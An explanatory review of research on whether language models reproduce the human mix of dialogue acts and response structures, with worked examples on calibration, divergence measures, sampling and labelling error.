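# Do language models match the spread of human responses, and what follows for choosing and evaluating their outputs?

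## What does it mean for a language model to be calibrated over response structure?

A language model assigns probabilities to text. Given a prompt, which may be an instruction or the conversation so far, it spreads probability over all the replies that could follow. People's replies to the same prompt vary too. Out of a hundred people, some will answer it, some will ask something back, and a few will offer to help. A model is calibrated, in a less familiar sense of the word, when its distribution over these kinds of reply matches the human one. This matters when a model stands in for people, for instance as a user simulator (a language model that plays the user when developers train or test an assistant), and when software must pick one of a model's many possible replies.

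*Structure-Conditional Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding* (Eikema, Rutkiewicz and Giulianelli, 2025) gives an example. One speaker says the mountains would be a great place for the lab retreat, and the other calls that a wonderful choice. The first speaker could then reply in at least four ways. She could add that the mountains suit outdoor team activities, ask what her colleague most looks forward to there, tell him to look at venues online, or offer to make the arrangements herself.

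These four turns differ in their dialogue act, meaning what an utterance does in a conversation. An inform gives the listener information that the speaker believes is correct and new to the listener. A question seeks information. A directive requests, suggests or instructs an action. A commissive commits the speaker to an action or turns down a request. The scheme comes from Amanova, Petukhova and Klakow. *DailyDialog* (Li, Su and colleagues, 2017) used it to label every utterance in 13,118 everyday conversations gathered from websites for learners of English.

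The act is a latent response structure, meaning a property that shapes a response although nothing in the text marks it. The offer about the retreat ("Shall I make the necessary arrangements?") is grammatically a question and is a commissive only because of its function. Eikema and colleagues also apply the term to the emotion a reply conveys and to its layout as a sentence, paragraph, list or table.

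Dialogue act labels are less clear-cut than they look in a table of shares. The three annotators of DailyDialog reached 78.9 percent agreement, and in 18.3 percent of the conversations a speaker answers a question and asks a new one in the same turn. In *Pragmatically Appropriate Diversity for Dialogue Evaluation*, Stasaski and Hearst (2023) assume one act per utterance but note that an utterance can carry several. Any count of acts that gives each turn a single label makes the same simplification.

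### From strings to kinds of response

A typical language model assigns probabilities to tokens, which are words or parts of words, rather than directly to acts. The probability of a whole reply is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Aziz and Eikema give an example in *Harnessing LM Uncertainty for Decision Making*, where the prompt asks who pushed Big Bird. The first token "it" has probability 0.15, "was" after it has 0.25, "Elmo" after that has 0.2, and the end of the reply has 0.7, so the reply "it was Elmo" has probability 0.15 × 0.25 × 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.00525. The probabilities of all possible replies y to a prompt x make up the response distribution, P(y|x).

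Single entries in such a distribution are tiny and hard to interpret, because many strings do the same job. It helps to sort the replies into kinds and add up. If s stands for a kind, such as inform, then

P(s|x) = Σ P(y|x), summed over all replies y of kind s.

These shares, one per kind, are the model's structure mix for that prompt. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) define the same operation for answers to factual questions, where "Paris" and "It's Paris" belong to one class. Their definition allows any rule for sorting strings into classes, so it also covers sorting by dialogue act. Nobody can list every possible reply, so a researcher estimates the shares by sampling perhaps a hundred replies, labeling each by hand or with a classifier, and counting how many fall into each class.

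People responding to the same context can have different communicative goals, and they can word the same goal in many ways. *What Comes Next?* (Giulianelli, Baan and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes these two sources of variation and calls their combined effect production variability. Translation fixes the goal almost completely, while a turn in a conversation often leaves it wide open. The probability of a reply y of kind s in context x is P(s|x) × P(y|x,s), the share of replies of that kind times the probability of that wording within the kind. The structure mix consists of only the first factor. If a model produced a hundred different remarks about mountain scenery, its output would score as varied on a count of distinct words, even though its structure mix was all inform.

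This factorisation describes only the output. Eikema and colleagues assume that a speaker first selects a structure, knowingly or not, and then puts it into words. A language model need not have this separate step. As Aziz and Eikema point out, its uncertainty is defined directly over token sequences, so the mix of structures has to be inferred from outside the model.

### Calibration against people

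In most of machine learning, calibration links confidence to accuracy. A calibrated classifier is right in 80 percent of the cases in which it is 80 percent confident. Nakkiran and colleagues extend this to free text by treating the share of the largest answer class as the model's confidence. Among questions with 70 percent confidence, that class should hold the correct answer 70 percent of the time. Both definitions require a correct answer, and the remark about the lab retreat has no correct reply.

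In the other sense, calibration means matching a human population instead of the truth. Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, call a model distributionally pluralistic with respect to a group of people if, for a given prompt, it is as likely to give each response as the group is. Calibration over structure applies this to kinds of response, so that in a given context the model produces each kind as often as a stated human population does. This is a weaker condition than distributional pluralism, since a model may ask questions as often as people do and still ask odd ones. It also depends on how responses are divided into kinds, and a model could be calibrated over dialogue acts but badly calibrated over layout.

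A model can score very differently on the two senses of calibration. In *Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree*, Baan, Aziz and colleagues (2022) used a dataset of items on which earlier annotators had disagreed. Each item had 100 human judgements on whether one sentence follows from another, conflicts with it, or does neither. Baan and colleagues imagined an oracle that reproduces the human vote shares exactly. The standard measure counts the majority vote as correct, so the oracle is always right, but its confidence on divided items is well below 100 percent. Its calibration error was 0.25, worse than the 0.14 of an ordinary trained classifier. Rescaling that classifier's probabilities cut its calibration error to 0.03 but reduced its average distance from the human votes only from 0.26 to 0.22. The study tested labels, not replies, but the same reasoning applies to both, so a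 good score on the usual kind of calibration is weak evidence that a model matches people.

Stating the population matters because the way replies are collected can affect their variety. Giulianelli and colleagues warn that asking one person for several distinct replies may inflate variety, while independent respondents may all give the same first idea. For DailyDialog++, an extension of DailyDialog with extra human replies, two or three annotators wrote one to three replies each, under instructions to avoid short generic ones such as "Sure". A bare "Sure" often accepts a request, which makes it a commissive, so the instruction may have reduced the number of commissives in particular.

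Matching the spread of human responses is not always desirable. Sorensen and colleagues point out that common responses can be harmful and that some uses call for tightly controlled behaviour. Their case for matching is strongest when a model simulates a population, as in piloting a survey.

### What the decoding rule adds

A decoding rule turns the model's distribution into the text users see. Plain sampling draws each token at random according to the model's probabilities, so over many sampled replies the kinds of reply appear in the proportions of the structure mix. Temperature is a setting that rescales the token probabilities before each draw. Values below 1 exaggerate the differences between them, and values above 1 reduce those differences. Greedy decoding takes the most likely token at every step, which approximates the single most likely reply.

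Suppose that, for some prompt, a model assigns 60 percent probability to inform responses and 40 percent to question responses. Plain sampling produces roughly a 60/40 mix. A rule that always picks the likeliest response can produce 100/0, because it gives the same response every time. Lowering the sampling temperature gives a mix in between. If the kind of response depended only on which of two first tokens the model picked, a temperature of 0.5 would square both shares and rescale them, giving about 69/31.

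The likeliest single reply need not even belong to the likelier kind. Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021), in *Surface Form Competition*, describe how different wordings of one concept, such as "computer" and "PC", compete for a limited amount of probability. If the 60 percent for inform is divided evenly over sixty wordings, each gets 0.01; if the 40 percent for question is divided evenly over ten, each gets 0.04, so the likeliest single reply is a question. Similarly, in Aziz and Eikema's illustrative table for the Big Bird question, the top entry is an empty reply, at 0.0085, although three replies that name Elmo add up to 0.0120.

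A narrow mix in a system's output may therefore come from the model or from the decoding rule. To look at the model alone, one has to sample at temperature 1 without cutting off unlikely tokens. More elaborate decoding rules, such as minimum Bayes risk (MBR) decoding, also affect the output. MBR chooses the candidate with the highest average score against samples from the model.

The model's mix of response structures depends on its training. A base model is trained only to predict text, which favours matching the frequencies in that text. Post-training then uses demonstrations, preferences or rewards, which do not necessarily favour the same frequencies.

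### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose many people write the next turn in the lab-retreat conversation, and a researcher draws many samples from a model for the same turn.

| Dialogue act | People | Model | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inform | 0.45 | 0.85 | +0.40 |
| Question | 0.30 | 0.08 | −0.22 |
| Directive | 0.15 | 0.05 | −0.10 |
| Commissive | 0.10 | 0.02 | −0.08 |

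The total variation distance is half the sum of the absolute differences, which here is 0.40. This means that 40% of the model's replies would have to change to a different kind for the two mixes to match. Whether 0.40 is large depends on how much two groups of people would differ on the same context, a comparison called the human control.

A second number, the entropy −Σ p ln p, measures the spread of each mix by itself. It is about 1.24 for the people and 0.57 for the model. The exponential of the entropy is the effective number, which is how many equally common kinds would give the same spread. It is 3.4 acts for the people and 1.8 for the model, out of a possible 4. A mix is over-concentrated if, like the model's, it puts more weight on a few kinds than people do.

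A model can match the spread of human responses without matching their mix. If a model reversed the human shares, so that 0.10 of its replies informed and 0.45 made a commitment, its effective number would still be 3.4, but its distance from people would be 0.50, which is worse than for the over-concentrated model. The survey *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) counts a study as testing a distributional match only if it compares response frequencies with those of people. Measuring diversity, entropy or coverage alone is not enough.

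*Generation Space Size* (Yu, Jabbar and colleagues, 2025) uses "miscalibrated" in a related sense, for a model whose set of distinct possible outputs is too small for a creative task or too large for a factual one. Its benchmark consists of 9,300 pairs of prompts in which one prompt plainly allows more outputs than the other, as "Write an email" allows more than "Write an email to Dan". This sense concerns only the size of the set, so the upside-down mix would look well calibrated.

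### Agreement in the aggregate

The invented human shares are close to some real ones. Li and colleagues counted 45.2 percent informs, 28.6 percent questions, 16.8 percent directives and 9.4 percent commissives among roughly 103,000 utterances. But those figures pool every turn of every conversation, and the shares in any single context may differ. For example, informs commonly follow questions in these data, and commissives commonly follow directives.

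Stasaski and Hearst studied how the preceding dialogue act affects the variety of replies, using five human responses to each of 9,192 conversations. They scored each set of responses by whether its members contradicted or implied one another, with more contradiction giving a higher score. The average was 5.72 after a question and 4.29 after a commissive, such as a promise or an offer. The size of the effect is uncertain, because a second measure, based on similarity of meaning, changed little, and the contradiction score may favour yes-or-no questions by counting "yes" and "no" as far apart. The direction of the effect fits ordinary experience. When one speaker in their example apologises for keeping the other waiting, most of the replies treat the apology as unnecessary.

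Two more invented contexts show what pooling can hide. In one, someone asks when the bank opens, and in the other, a friend announces a job offer in another city. The model produces the same mix of response structures in both.

| Dialogue act | People, bank question | People, job news | Model, both contexts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inform | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.45 |
| Question | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| Directive | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.15 |
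| Commissive | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.10 |

With equal numbers of replies from each context, the pooled human shares are 0.45, 0.30, 0.15 and 0.10, the same as the model's, so the corpus-level match is perfect. Yet the total variation distance in each context is 0.35, almost as large as in the lab-retreat example. A model that swapped the two human mixes, questioning the person who asked about the bank and lecturing the friend with the news, would also match perfectly in the aggregate, but its distance would be 0.70 in each context. Baan and colleagues and Giulianelli and colleagues both argue for comparing models with people one context at a time.

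### The inform conjecture

The 0.85 on inform in the lab-retreat example follows a suggestion by Eikema and colleagues. They list as a limitation of their study its assumption that language models represent uncertainty over structures accurately. For example, a model might put most of its probability on inform when people would spread over more kinds of reply. They did not measure whether this happens, and their main dataset could not show it. They told a model, the 13-billion-parameter OLMo 2, which act to produce and collected 25 replies for each of the four acts in every context, so each act has a share of 0.25 by construction.

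They cite Giulianelli and colleagues when they raise the doubt, but that study's result for conversation points partly the other way. Replies from DialoGPT, a dialogue model from 2020, varied more than people's did, and the researchers attributed some of the poor fit to wrong acts or too wide a variety of acts. One of their cases is still close to the conjecture. When a speaker said he had a business call to take, the human respondents all gave brief assent, while the model mostly produced long statements, some of them incoherent. The study measured distances between texts and did not count acts, so it cannot show how often this happened. DialoGPT also predates the preference-based post-training that became routine for chat assistants, so its excess variety is a poor guide to how much their replies vary.

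## How is a model's spread of responses compared with people's?

The DialoGPT result came from measuring how much replies to the same conversation differ from one another. Researchers also sort replies into kinds and compare the share of each kind among human and model replies, as in the lab-retreat table. A less common method fits a simple statistical model of how texts are organised and uses it to score human and generated text. These methods can give conflicting results for the same language model. Applying either of the first two to one context at a time requires several human replies to each context, which few datasets contain.

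### Distances between replies

Giulianelli and colleagues used three measures of the distance between two texts, each running from 0 to 1, with higher values for less similar texts. The lexical distance is the fraction of all the words in the two texts that have no match in the other text. The syntactic distance applies the same calculation to pairs of neighbouring parts of speech, such as an adjective followed by a noun. The semantic distance compares sentence embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a neural network computes so that sentences with similar meanings get similar lists.

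For each context, a researcher then collects three sets of distances:

- H, between pairs of human replies
- M, between pairs of model replies
- C, between a model reply and a human reply

The mean of M minus the mean of H is positive if the model's replies vary more than people's and negative if they vary less. Two sets can have the same mean but different shapes, so Giulianelli and colleagues also use the Wasserstein distance, the average amount by which the values in one set must move to turn it into the other. If the human distances are 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6 and the model's are 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, the means are equal but the Wasserstein distance is (0.2 + 0 + 0.2)/3, or about 0.13.

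Both M and C need to be compared with H, because either comparison alone can miss a mismatch. Suppose the distance between two replies is 0 if they have the same dialogue act and 1 if they have different acts. With the human shares p from the lab-retreat example, the mean of H is 1 − Σp² = 0.675. The model that reverses the human shares has the same mean M, so the mismatch appears only in the model-to-human distance C, whose mean is 1 − Σpq = 0.82, where q stands for the model's shares. A model that always asked a question would have a mean C of 0.70, close to the human 0.675, although its own replies would never differ in act.

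In 1996 Maa, Pearl and Bartoszyński proved that two distributions are equal exactly when the distances within the first group, within the second group and between the groups all follow the same distribution. The review *Methods for Quantifying Dataset Similarity* (2023) notes that this holds in general for discrete distributions, which include distributions over texts. For the same-act distance, twice the mean of C, minus the means of M and H, equals Σ(p − q)², which is zero only if every share matches.

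### Four tasks in 2023

Giulianelli and colleagues compared 10 samples from a model with up to 10 human texts for each input (five in dialogue). The last three columns below give the mean of M minus the mean of H under plain sampling.

| Task | Inputs | Model | Words | Parts of speech | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English–German translation | 500 | Opus-MT | −0.25 | −0.15 | −0.13 |
| Text simplification | 2,000 | Flan-T5 | −0.04 | −0.05 | −0.02 |
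| Stories from a prompt | 759 | GPT-2 | 0.00 | +0.07 | 0.00 |
| Open-ended dialogue | 1,028 | DialoGPT | +0.06 | +0.04 | +0.06 |

People varied most in dialogue, on all three distances. Their stories were nearly as varied as their dialogue in words and content, but nearly as uniform in syntax as their translations. The study's main result is that the models varied less than people in translation and simplification and more in stories and dialogue. These differences were very uneven in size, though, and the excess in stories was almost entirely in syntax.

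In one example of the translation shortfall, ten people rendered "reacted cautiously" in six ways, while all ten samples from Opus-MT used the same phrase. Some of the shortfall may come from label smoothing, a training technique that moves some of the target probability for each next token to other tokens and is known to distort samples drawn directly from the model's probabilities.

In the business-call case, by contrast, the people agreed on what to do with their turn, while DialoGPT's replies varied widely and included "You don't need a business call. You need a friend". Giulianelli and colleagues found that the worst mismatches in dialogue involved varied and often inadequate replies like these more frequently than short generic ones.

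As a baseline, they split the human texts for each input into two groups and measured the Wasserstein distance between them. For stories, this human control was 0.03 for words, 0.03 for parts of speech and 0.05 for meaning. The distances between M and H were 0.07, 0.11 and 0.10. GPT-2's stories therefore differed from people's clearly more than people's differed from each other, even in vocabulary, where the average difference was zero. The dialogue data had too few replies per context for a control, so it is hard to judge how large DialoGPT's mismatch is.

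The study also reports that the choice of sampler made little difference. Across lower temperatures and several rules that drop unlikely or untypical tokens, most settings gave results close to plain sampling. This conclusion rests mainly on comparing C with H, and the paper's appendix suggests that C is a less sensitive measure than M. In simplification, a very restrictive version of one sampler raised the lexical Wasserstein distance between C and H from 0.05 to 0.07, but raised the distance between M and H from 0.08 to 0.22. The sampler therefore seems to have little effect at the usual settings, but not at very restrictive ones.

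The same restrictive sampler cut DialoGPT's average excess variation in meaning from 0.065 to 0.016, but the Wasserstein distance stayed at 0.113. The sampler brought the average distance between replies closer to the human average without bringing the full distribution of distances any closer to the human one.

Later work does not give a clear direction. Garces Arias, Rodemann and Heumann (2025), in *The Geometry of Creative Variability*, applied similar distances to 100,000 stories from four models, the newest of them Llama 3.1 8B. They computed the average lexical, syntactic and semantic distance among ten stories for each of 500 prompts, and then measured the region that these 500 points cover. For two base models the region had about half the human volume, and for two instruction-tuned models it had 1.7 times the human volume. A large region means that the amount of variety differs a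 lot between prompts, so this result doesn't show that the tuned models wrote more varied stories for any one prompt. (The paper also cites the 2023 study as finding too little variety in GPT-2's stories, which is the reverse of what that study reported.)

Studies of newer models have mostly measured other kinds of output. *CogGym* (2026) compared people's answers on response scales with repeated model samples at temperature 1. GPT-5.2 showed 72 percent of the human variability, Gemini 3.1 Pro 38 percent and Claude Opus 10 percent. *How Human-Like Are Large Language Models?* (2026) measured 67 linguistic features and found that model text varied less than human text in four of five registers, but more in spoken conversation. The conversation finding fits the older DialoGPT result, but the comparison pools many texts, so it cannot show how replies to a single conversation vary.

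### Shares of each kind

Distances say little about which acts a model overuses. For that, a researcher has to label the replies and compare the shares. The total variation distance from the worked example, 0.40, is one such comparison. Another common choice is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which depends on the order of the two mixes:

Forward: KL(p‖q) = Σ p ln(p/q)

Backward: KL(q‖p) = Σ q ln(q/p)

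Here p again stands for the human shares and q for the model's. For the lab-retreat mixes the forward divergence is

0.45 ln(0.45/0.85) + 0.30 ln(0.30/0.08) + 0.15 ln(0.15/0.05) + 0.10 ln(0.10/0.02) = −0.29 + 0.40 + 0.16 + 0.16 ≈ 0.44 nats.

The backward divergence is 0.54 − 0.11 − 0.05 − 0.03 ≈ 0.35 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). The forward figure comes from the three acts the model neglects, so forward KL is better for detecting missing kinds of reply. The backward figure comes from the model's excess of informs, so backward KL is better for detecting kinds that people rarely produce. *DuplexGen* (2026) uses forward KL to compare a model's turn-taking predictions with human annotators' choices.

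Forward KL becomes infinite if the model never produces a kind that people use. This can easily happen by accident. A model with a true commissive share of 0.02 will produce no commissives at all in 13 percent of samples of 100 replies. The Jensen–Shannon divergence avoids the problem by comparing each mix with their average, m = (p + q)/2:

JS(p, q) = ½ KL(p‖m) + ½ KL(q‖m)

Jensen–Shannon divergence is the same in both directions and cannot exceed ln 2, about 0.69. It is 0.09 for the lab-retreat mixes. For a model that only informs, it is 0.24, while backward KL is 0.80 and forward KL is infinite.

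Responses can also be grouped by clustering instead of by a fixed set of labels. *MAUVE* (2021), a widely used measure of how close generated text is to human text, computes embeddings of the texts, clusters them and compares the shares of human and generated texts that fall in each cluster. A later paper, *MAUVE Scores for Generative Models* (2022), uses 500 clusters by default and adds one half to every count so that an empty cluster does not produce an infinite divergence. Researchers group the behaviour of simulated users in a similar way. Clustering avoids the work of labelling, but the clusters may not correspond to dialogue acts. For example, replies about mountains may share a cluster whether they give information or ask a question. MAUVE also pools texts from many contexts, so it measures how well the corpora match overall.

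Comparing the spread of responses requires deciding which differences count. A participant interviewed for *Beyond One Output* (2026) described model stories that had different plots but were all about a boy named Joe and a dog named Fido. Those stories would count as varied if compared by plot but not if compared by character names.

### Model criticism in latent space

Giving each reply a single label ignores the order of its parts. A supportive reply might acknowledge a feeling before giving advice, and an article's sections normally follow a certain sequence. *Model Criticism for Long-Form Text Generation* (Deng, Kuleshov and Rush, 2022) tests such structure by assuming a simple process, called the critic, that could have generated the text. The critic first draws a hidden structure z, such as a sequence of section types, with probability P(z), and then draws the text given that structure.

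The researcher fits the critic to real text, infers the hidden structure z of each real and generated text, and averages −ln P(z) over each collection. For a sequence of n structures, dividing the average by n and taking the exponential gives the latent perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely options at each step under the critic. Real and generated text should have about the same latent perplexity.

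A lower value is not necessarily better. Suppose the structure is a single dialogue act and the critic uses the human shares from the lab-retreat example. People's replies then score 1.24, the entropy of their mix. The over-concentrated model scores 0.92 because it usually produces the most common act. It would look more human than people do if we judged by likelihood alone. Deng and colleagues saw a mild case of this, where generated Wikipedia articles scored 4.67 and real ones 4.80.

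They started with artificial data whose hidden structure they knew. A transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models, predicted the next token almost as well as possible, with a perplexity of 2.28 against an ideal 1.99. But its latent perplexity was 64.8, compared with 44.3 for the data. The model had learned the local patterns much better than the order of the hidden states.

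For real text they fine-tuned small versions of GPT-2 and GPT-Neo and tested three properties:

- **Coherence.** The critic modelled which section types follow one another in scientific and Wikipedia articles. Without section titles in its training data, GPT-2 reached a latent perplexity of 9.52 on arXiv papers, against 3.87 for real papers. With titles it reached 6.72, although its ordinary perplexity hardly changed. On Wikipedia, a common error was to repeat the same type of section.
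- **Coreference.** The critic modelled sequences of names and pronouns in articles about films. Real articles scored 6.26, GPT-2 7.22 and GPT-Neo 6.93.
- **Topic.** The critic modelled which topics occur together in a document. Generated and real text scored nearly the same, for example 123.3 and 124.7 for GPT-2 on Wikipedia.

Larger versions of GPT-2, up to 1.5 billion parameters, predicted words better but did no better on coherence or coreference. This is weak evidence about current models, which are far larger and have had much more training. The more lasting result is that, on biomedical articles, latent perplexity ranked four model settings in the same order as human judges of coherence, while MAUVE put GPT-2 trained without titles slightly above GPT-2 trained with them.

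The method has two weaknesses here. First, it can detect only the structure the critic describes, so a good score on topics is no evidence about order. Second, Deng and colleagues pooled many documents, so they too measured how well whole corpora match.

### How many human replies are enough?

Five human replies per context are too few to estimate a mix of dialogue acts. The mixes from two groups of five people drawn from the population in the lab-retreat example will differ by an average total variation distance of about 0.38, almost as large as the over-concentrated model's true distance from people, 0.40. With 50 people in each group, the average difference falls to about 0.13, so a true distance of 0.40 is easy to detect. Also, in 59 percent of samples of five people, nobody would make a commitment, and backward KL would then be infinite for any model that ever makes one.

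*Predict the Next Word* (Ilia and Aziz, 2024) compared models with people using a dataset in which about 40 people had guessed the next word for each of 2,687 contexts. Two halves of the human group differed by 0.42 on average, which gives a baseline for judging the models. GPT-2 differed from people by 0.64 and ChatGPT by 0.76. Grouping the words by part of speech or by meaning led to similar conclusions, so different wordings of the same idea do not explain the gap. Ilia and Aziz also replaced some of GPT-2's distributions with human ones, and had to replace about 60 percent before the distances looked like those between people.

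A control can also show that a model matches people better than its score alone suggests. In *Learning to vary*, Groot, Lacunes and Ilia (2025) trained a version of Mistral 7B on many human answers to each context from the same dataset. Its distance from people fell from 0.81 to 0.50, close to their human control of 0.44. The lack of such a baseline is also part of a dispute over how repetitive models are on open-ended instructions.

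The way human responses are collected can distort the comparison, however many there are. In DailyDialog++, the same person often wrote several of the replies, and someone who had just accepted an invitation could decline it in the next reply for the sake of variety. If this inflated the human spread, DialoGPT exceeded the true human spread by more than the study found. Stories have the opposite problem, because their writers could read one another's work. One prompt asked for all the stories to be set in the same world. The human stories were similar, and GPT-2's, generated without access to the others, varied far more.

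### Errors in the labels

Hundreds of thousands of replies are too many to label by hand, so most studies of shares rely on a classifier or a language model. Suppose this labeller is right 80 percent of the time and otherwise picks one of the other three acts at random. If it labels both the human and the model replies, the measured distance in the lab-retreat example shrinks from 0.40 to 0.29. If people label the human replies and it labels only the model's, a perfectly calibrated model would appear 0.07 away from people.

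Real labellers are often worse than this on fine distinctions. *Leveraging Speech Acts for Low-Data and Cross-Domain Conversation Derailment Forecasting* (2026) compared a language model's labels with one author's on 85 sentences. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and is 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.88 with five broad classes but 0.53 with 51 narrow ones. In *The StudyChat Dataset* (2025), four human annotators also had trouble, reaching a kappa of only 0.58 on broad acts in new conversations. A language model agreed with them about as well as they agreed with each other.

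*Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) ran the same labeller three times on 34,882 utterances. All three labels matched for 40.9 percent of utterances, and only two matched for 58.8 percent. On average, then, two runs agreed on only about 60 percent of utterances. The paper describes this variation as minor, but the agreement seems too low for comparing single contexts. It may be adequate for pooled shares if the errors cancel out.

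Labelling errors that all go one way do not cancel out. *Benchmark Illusion* (2026) simulated a study with a true treatment effect of 1.0 and three imperfect annotators. Random errors reduced the estimate to 0.62. Two annotators who were more accurate overall, but whose errors affected only one group, produced estimates of 0.37 and 1.43. The same problem would arise here if a labeller read a model's polished offers as questions but recognised people's blunter ones as commissives. Hand-labelled samples of both the model's and people's responses would reveal this bias, which an overall accuracy figure would miss.

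Pairwise distances don't require labels, but they mix the choice of act with the choice of words and content, so a study of acts has to measure acts directly. "No, not this evening" and "Yes!" are both inform acts in answer to "Are you free tonight?", yet most distances would put them far apart. The statement "the mountains suit team activities" and the question "do the mountains suit team activities?" are different acts but share nearly all their words.

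### How much variety does a context allow?

Stasaski and Hearst first compared replies after four broad types of dialogue act, then after 42 narrower types. They identified the narrower types with a classifier that was about 83 percent accurate on its original data. By their contradiction score, replies varied most after yes-or-no questions and open questions, and least after thanks and closings such as "Goodbye".

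They then asked 28 creative writers to write replies and to rate how much different conversations invited varied replies. The writers' own replies averaged 7.3 on the contradiction score after a yes-or-no question, 2.6 after thanks and 2.3 after an apology. Only the difference between the yes-or-no question and the apology was statistically significant. The ratings showed a clearer order, with questions highest, then apologies, then thanks. One writer gave every conversation the highest score because, in their view, creative options are practically limitless.

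That writer has a point, because the instructions asked for "unique, interesting, and appropriate responses", so the study measured the range of replies a context allows more than how often people choose each one. Nearly everyone may answer "no problem" to an apology even though a writer can think of five alternatives. Still, the results are a good reason not to set one diversity target for all conversations. A model whose replies vary as much after "Goodbye" as after "How do you feel about it?" probably has the wrong spread for at least one of them.

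### Which people, and for what purpose?

Giulianelli and colleagues treat human variability as the target but allow that the desirable level may differ in specific applications. They also note that the human texts could come from a single person or from a particular community. This choice can change the result of the comparison. If half of a population always replies with a question and the other half always gives information, a model that does each half the time matches the population's spread but not that of any individual in it.

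The main purpose of a user simulator is to match people, both as a population and as individuals. *Focus particles and scalar inferences across humans and language models* (2026) argues that sampling one model many times is not equivalent to sampling many people, because human variation reflects stable differences between individuals. This doesn't affect calibration for a single reply, which depends only on the share of people who give each response. It matters over a whole conversation, because a simulated user who switches habits at every turn could match the population's mix of responses but resemble nobody in it.

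The case for matching the human mix of replies is much weaker for an assistant. In the invented bank example, 10 percent of people answered a question about opening hours with another question, and there is no obvious reason for an assistant to do the same. Replies in DailyDialog++ show what acquaintances might say to each other, while someone who consults an assistant usually wants competent help. A better target might be the share of users who would want each kind of reply, but the datasets above do not measure that. Until someone collects such data, the human mix is mainly useful for finding kinds of reply that an assistant fails to produce. Whether users are worse off without those replies would need separate evidence.

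## Do models use the same mix of dialogue acts as people in conversation?

Studies that count dialogue acts find that models and people use different mixes, but they don't show that models generally inform too much. Depending on the setting, models ask too few questions, ask too many or give too many instructions. There seems to be no direct test of Eikema and colleagues' conjecture about informs. Testing it would require sampling many replies from a model in each of many contexts and comparing the share of informs with people's.

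Li and colleagues labelled 45 percent of the utterances in DailyDialog as informs, which gives a rough human baseline. A model that informed in 85 percent of its turns across similar everyday conversations would be too concentrated on informs overall. But the baseline is pooled across conversations, and a tutor or therapist has no reason to use the same mix of acts as two friends planning a dinner. It would be fairer to compare the model with a person who had the same role in the same conversation.

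### Too few questions from GPT-3.5

*Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations* (Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues, 2023) compares how often models and people use three dialogue acts that help people understand each other. A clarification question clears up something already said ("Did you mean...?"). A follow-up question asks for more about it. An acknowledgement, in this study, is a turn that only signals understanding, such as "I see".

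They took 100 conversations from each of three collections: emotional support chats between crowd workers, online English lessons, and chats in which one person asks another to donate to charity. At each turn of the supporter, teacher or persuader, they gave GPT-3.5 the human messages so far and an instruction, such as to role-play a therapist, and generated one message. They left the model's replies out of later prompts, so those replies never affected later turns. GPT-4 then labelled each human and model message with at most one of the three acts.

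| Setting | Act | People | GPT-3.5 | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional support | Follow-up | 27.9% | 10.8% | 0.12 |
| | Acknowledgement | 12.9% | 1.1% | 0.03 |
| | Clarification | 3.1% | 0% | 0.00 |
| English lessons | Follow-up | 12.0% | 11.6% | 0.17 |
| | Acknowledgement | 16.6% | 5.7% | 0.18 |
| | Clarification | 3.8% | 0.6% | 0.00 |
| Persuasion | Follow-up | 8.2% | 1.7% | 0.03 |
| | Acknowledgement | 6.1% | 1.8% | 0.26 |
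| | Clarification | 0.3% | 0% | 0.00 |

The paper reports that models used on average 64.3 percent fewer follow-up questions and 83.4 percent fewer acknowledgements than people, but the reductions in its table average only about 48 and 76 percent. Both sets of figures show a clear shortfall, though its size depends heavily on the setting. In the English lessons, models asked almost as many follow-up questions as people.

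The kappa column shows how closely the model and the person agreed on when to use each act. People only partly agree with each other, too. When pairs of mental health workers independently wrote the next message for 50 support chats, their kappa was 0.36 for follow-up questions, 0.29 for acknowledgements and 0.48 for clarifications, though the last figure is based on only four clarifications. GPT-3.5's kappa was far lower for all three acts.

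A model can also ask questions as often as people do but at different points. GPT-3.5 Instruct asked follow-up questions in 29.4 percent of support turns, close to the human 27.9 percent, yet its kappa was only 0.22. When Shaikh and colleagues told the ordinary GPT-3.5 to ask questions where necessary but not overdo it, its follow-up questions rose to 42.3 percent of turns, well above the human rate, and its kappa reached only 0.26.

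These results are mainly of historical interest because GPT-3.5 is several generations behind current models. They also don't show which dialogue acts replaced the questions GPT-3.5 didn't ask. In one chat, someone was sad that friends at work resented their new job. The human supporter asked whether the person was happy about the position, while GPT-3.5 offered sympathy and general advice. DailyDialog's scheme counts suggestions as directives, so a model could ask fewer questions without using more informs.

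### Over-long answers in real use

Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues (2025), in *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding*, labelled what assistants did in conversations with their own users, whereas the 2023 study put a model into conversations between people. They used 110,688 messages from WildChat, a public collection of conversations with OpenAI models, and 26,200 from Microsoft's Bing Chat. They compared these with 980 messages from MultiWOZ, in which a person plays an automated assistant.

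The models asked for clarification about as often as people in the same role: both the models and the human assistants in MultiWOZ did so in 2 percent of their turns. This evidence is weak, because 2 percent of the human assistants' turns is only about ten messages. The paper's headline finding that models clarify a third as often as humans is based on a comparison with users, who asked for clarification in 6 percent of their turns but have a different job from assistants.

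Two other differences are clearer when the models are compared with human assistants. The models gave more than the user had reasonably asked for in 45 percent of their turns, compared with 5 percent for human assistants. Users asked 15.6 times as many follow-up questions as the models, but only 1.7 times as many as the human assistants. The tasks may explain some of this, because people ask chatbots for essays and code, where it is easier to give too much than with the requests in MultiWOZ.

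Over-long answers are the best support in these logs for the conjecture that models inform more often than people do, because the extra material is presumably mostly information. But the excess is within turns, so a model could tell users far too much each time it informs and still inform in the same share of its turns as people do.

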